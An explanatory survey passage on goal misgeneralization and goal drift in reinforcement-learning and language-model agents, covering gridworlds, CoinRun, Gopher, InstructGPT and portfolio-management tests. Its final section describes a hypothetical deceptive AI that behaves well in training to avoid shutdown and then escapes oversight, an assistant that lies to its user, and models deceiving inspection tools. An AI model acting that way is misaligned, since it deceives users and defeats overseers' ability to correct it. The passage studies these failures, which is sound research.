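In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent was also drawn to useless objects, in this case keys. It succeeded every time in a gridworld where it needed a key to unlock a door, but where the key had no use, it still picked one up in 17% of its runs. When it could choose between two paths, only one of which held a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. An agent indifferent to keys would do so about half the time if the paths were otherwise alike. The attraction may come from what the model had learned about keys in general, whereas the shield habit came from one game in which shields were nearly always useful.

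### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent's only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the level. The coin is always at the right-hand end in training, so "go right" and "go to the coin" earn the same reward. More training of this kind would give the agent no reason to prefer the coin. In the Monster Gridworld, the reward does favour the intended policy, though only slightly in short episodes.

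When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably in the test, and increasing that share helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied the coin's position in all the training levels, only within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent coped with coins placed anywhere.

The two teams' results differ slightly on whether agents trained with a fixed coin had learned anything about it. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, by their estimate. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent scored almost the same as before, which suggests that it had been hitting the coin only by accident.

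A little variety in training does not always prevent misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

### The other cases in the paper

Tree Gridworld began as a version of the Monster Gridworld for agents that never stop learning. Rohin Shah recalled that the team could not find a learning algorithm that worked in that version and that the agents typically didn't even learn to collect shields. The team then removed the shields and found it could show a similar problem without them.

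In the simpler game, the agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops, and new trees appear more often when more are standing. Under the formula that Shah and colleagues used, the chance of a new tree on any step is about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. While the agent still chopped poorly, getting better at chopping always raised its score. Once it was skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and scored almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

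In the Tree Gridworld, as in the Monster Gridworld, the agent's own success creates the unfamiliar situation. But the Tree Gridworld agent does too much of what earns reward. It can recover because it is still learning, while the 25-step agent's policy stays fixed during the test. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out for good and the agent could not recover.

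Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, made a mistake much closer to collecting surplus shields. Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt with ten worked sums, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asks the user for the missing values before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Asking is a way to find out what one doesn't know, and Shah recalled that the team had been looking for a case where a system learns to gather information for its own sake. This case involved only the ten examples in the prompt, with no reinforcement learning.

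The agent that visits coloured spheres also treats a means as an end. In training, its partner always knew the right order, so following the partner was a good way to learn it. With a misleading partner, the agent kept following and scored far worse than a random policy. This agent receives its past rewards as part of its input, so every wrong sphere gave it evidence that the partner was unreliable. The shield-collecting agent gets no such evidence, because collecting a shield gives a reward of 0 whether or not the shield is useful. The spheres example is also better evidence that such failures arise on their own, because nobody had designed the agent to show one.

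InstructGPT is harder to classify. OpenAI trained this language model on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This is goal misgeneralization if the people who rated its answers in training would have preferred a refusal, but specification gaming if they would have preferred the advice, because then the feedback itself was wrong. The raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, and one of the model's creators guessed that they had disagreed about such answers. Shah and colleagues therefore call it only a possible example of goal misgeneralization.

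### When the reward treats a means as an end

Marklund and colleagues study a similar confusion of means and ends, but in their case the mistake is in the reward. Their example, in which an agent stops for good at an intermediate state, has three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε on each step.
- In the intermediate state, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
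- At the goal, the reward is *M*. The agent then returns to the common state.

Under the true reward, an agent that always moves on earns an average of ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, or about 0.97 with ε = 0.01 and *M* = 100. Suppose the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of *M*/20, or 5 points. By their scoring, an agent that stays there earns 5 per step, while one that always moves on earns about 1.03. Training to maximize the designers' reward therefore favours staying, even though an agent that stays gets −1 per step under the true reward.

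Designers can introduce this mistake without setting any rewards by hand. Many systems learn their reward from people's choices, and people often choose things for what they lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if people choose this way, a standard learning method can treat a state's value (the reward expected to follow from it) as the reward for being there. They point to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on the game with a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

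If an agent misbehaves due to a faulty reward, more training on that reward would not help, because the agent is already doing what scores best. The gridworld's reward was correct, so training on longer episodes could stop the agent from collecting shields after the monsters are gone.

### Goals that outlast later training

An agent can also keep an outdated goal after its designers retrain it for something else. Brown and Young studied this in 8-by-8 mazes, each containing an object with a particular colour and shape. The agent earned +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Their main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve trained on a single object for 3 million steps, and the other 96 had a further 3 million steps of training on a second object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

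The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using three quarters of an agent's pairs, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted the favoured object about 90% of the time.

When agents were trained on one goal and then another, a colour or shape that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in comparable agents that had never trained on it. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, as with a red diamond followed by a red cross, the agent came to value red more and crosses less than it otherwise would have. The order of training had a small effect overall, and a predictive model that ignored it did nearly as well as one that included it.

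The shield habit makes the agent collect fewer apples, so further training on boards without monsters can correct it. These results don't contradict that, because the second-stage mazes in the main analysis contained only the new object, and a preference for the old one never reduced the agent's reward. The experiments also used only one random seed per agent, one kind of network and one kind of maze.

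### Goal drift in language-model agents

Language-model agents usually receive their goals in words, and they may have to pursue an instrumental goal for a while before returning to the main one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents do return. They looked for goal drift, a tendency to deviate from the original goal over time, and in particular for early signs that an agent might adopt an instrumental goal permanently.

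In their test, an agent manages a simulated share portfolio. Its assigned goal is to minimize carbon emissions, but its instructions are to maximize profit first, until the fund reaches a certain size. Over the 10 steps after that point, the researchers measured whether the agent invested its budget in low-emission shares and whether it sold the high-emission ones it already held.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but to very different degrees. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps, and its new investments never drifted in 240 runs. Failing to sell old shares was generally a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones. The shield-collecting agent makes the opposite mistake, because it could keep its old shields without harm but spends time collecting more.

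To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most models then drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions did not explain the drift. When they replaced only the agent's own side of the record with random text, drift increased with the number of such examples. The researchers consider this only suggestive evidence that the agents were imitating their own earlier behaviour, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, a long record of pursuing profit has an effect like that of short training episodes in the gridworld, except that the network does not change.

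*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models from 2025 and reversed the goals, so that profit was the main goal and cutting emissions was a temporary means to it. The models consistently identified when to switch back to profit. Most then drifted little, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble acting on the goal they had identified.

The models did worse when they inherited a portfolio and the record of past decisions from GPT-4o mini. After a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 steps of taking over. The others put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the low-emission ones they had inherited. This failure is harder to describe as a wrong goal, because the agents could identify the right goal and partly acted on it.

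Drift is easy to score in these tests because the instructions specify when the temporary goal ends. Real tasks are often less clear. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is no general criterion for goal drift, and that it is hard to tell apart from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities in response to new intelligence.

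### Deceptive models

Shah and colleagues also use goal misgeneralization to explain how correct feedback could produce a deceptive AI system. They imagine two very knowledgeable and intelligent systems. The intended system does its task as the designers wanted. The deceptive system has some other goal, but behaves well during training because it knows the designers may shut it down if it doesn't. Both systems behave identically in training, so they would get the same scores even if the scoring were perfect. If training produces the deceptive system, it will look for ways to escape human oversight and pursue its own goal.

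The Monster Gridworld illustrates only the first step of this argument, that correct feedback may not distinguish an intended policy from an unintended one. Even that parallel is inexact, because always putting shields first earned slightly less reward in training than the intended policy, while the two imagined systems earn exactly the same.

The argument also requires a system that knows people are watching it, understands what they want and behaves well to avoid being shut down. The shield-collecting agent observes only the board and its stock of shields. Its input contains nothing about its designers, its training or the possibility of shutdown, and it does not hide the surplus shields it collects.

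Another hypothetical example in the paper falls between the two. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI assistant schedules Alice's social life and learns to book restaurants, because she usually meets her friends there. During the pandemic she asks for a video call instead, and the assistant persuades her to go out by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. The restaurants, like the shields, were once a good means to an end but no longer are. Unlike the gridworld agent, the assistant needs some understanding of Alice's beliefs to deceive her, but it need not have been hiding anything during training.

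Training could correct the shield habit because the agent never hid it. A deceptive system would behave well in any training situation where it expected its overseers to notice bad behaviour, so adding more such situations might not change its goal. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest looking for signs that a system knows its actions are unwanted, either by examining its internal computation or by using other models to help evaluate it. They warn that training a system to pass checks on its internal computation could lead it to deceive the inspection tools too.
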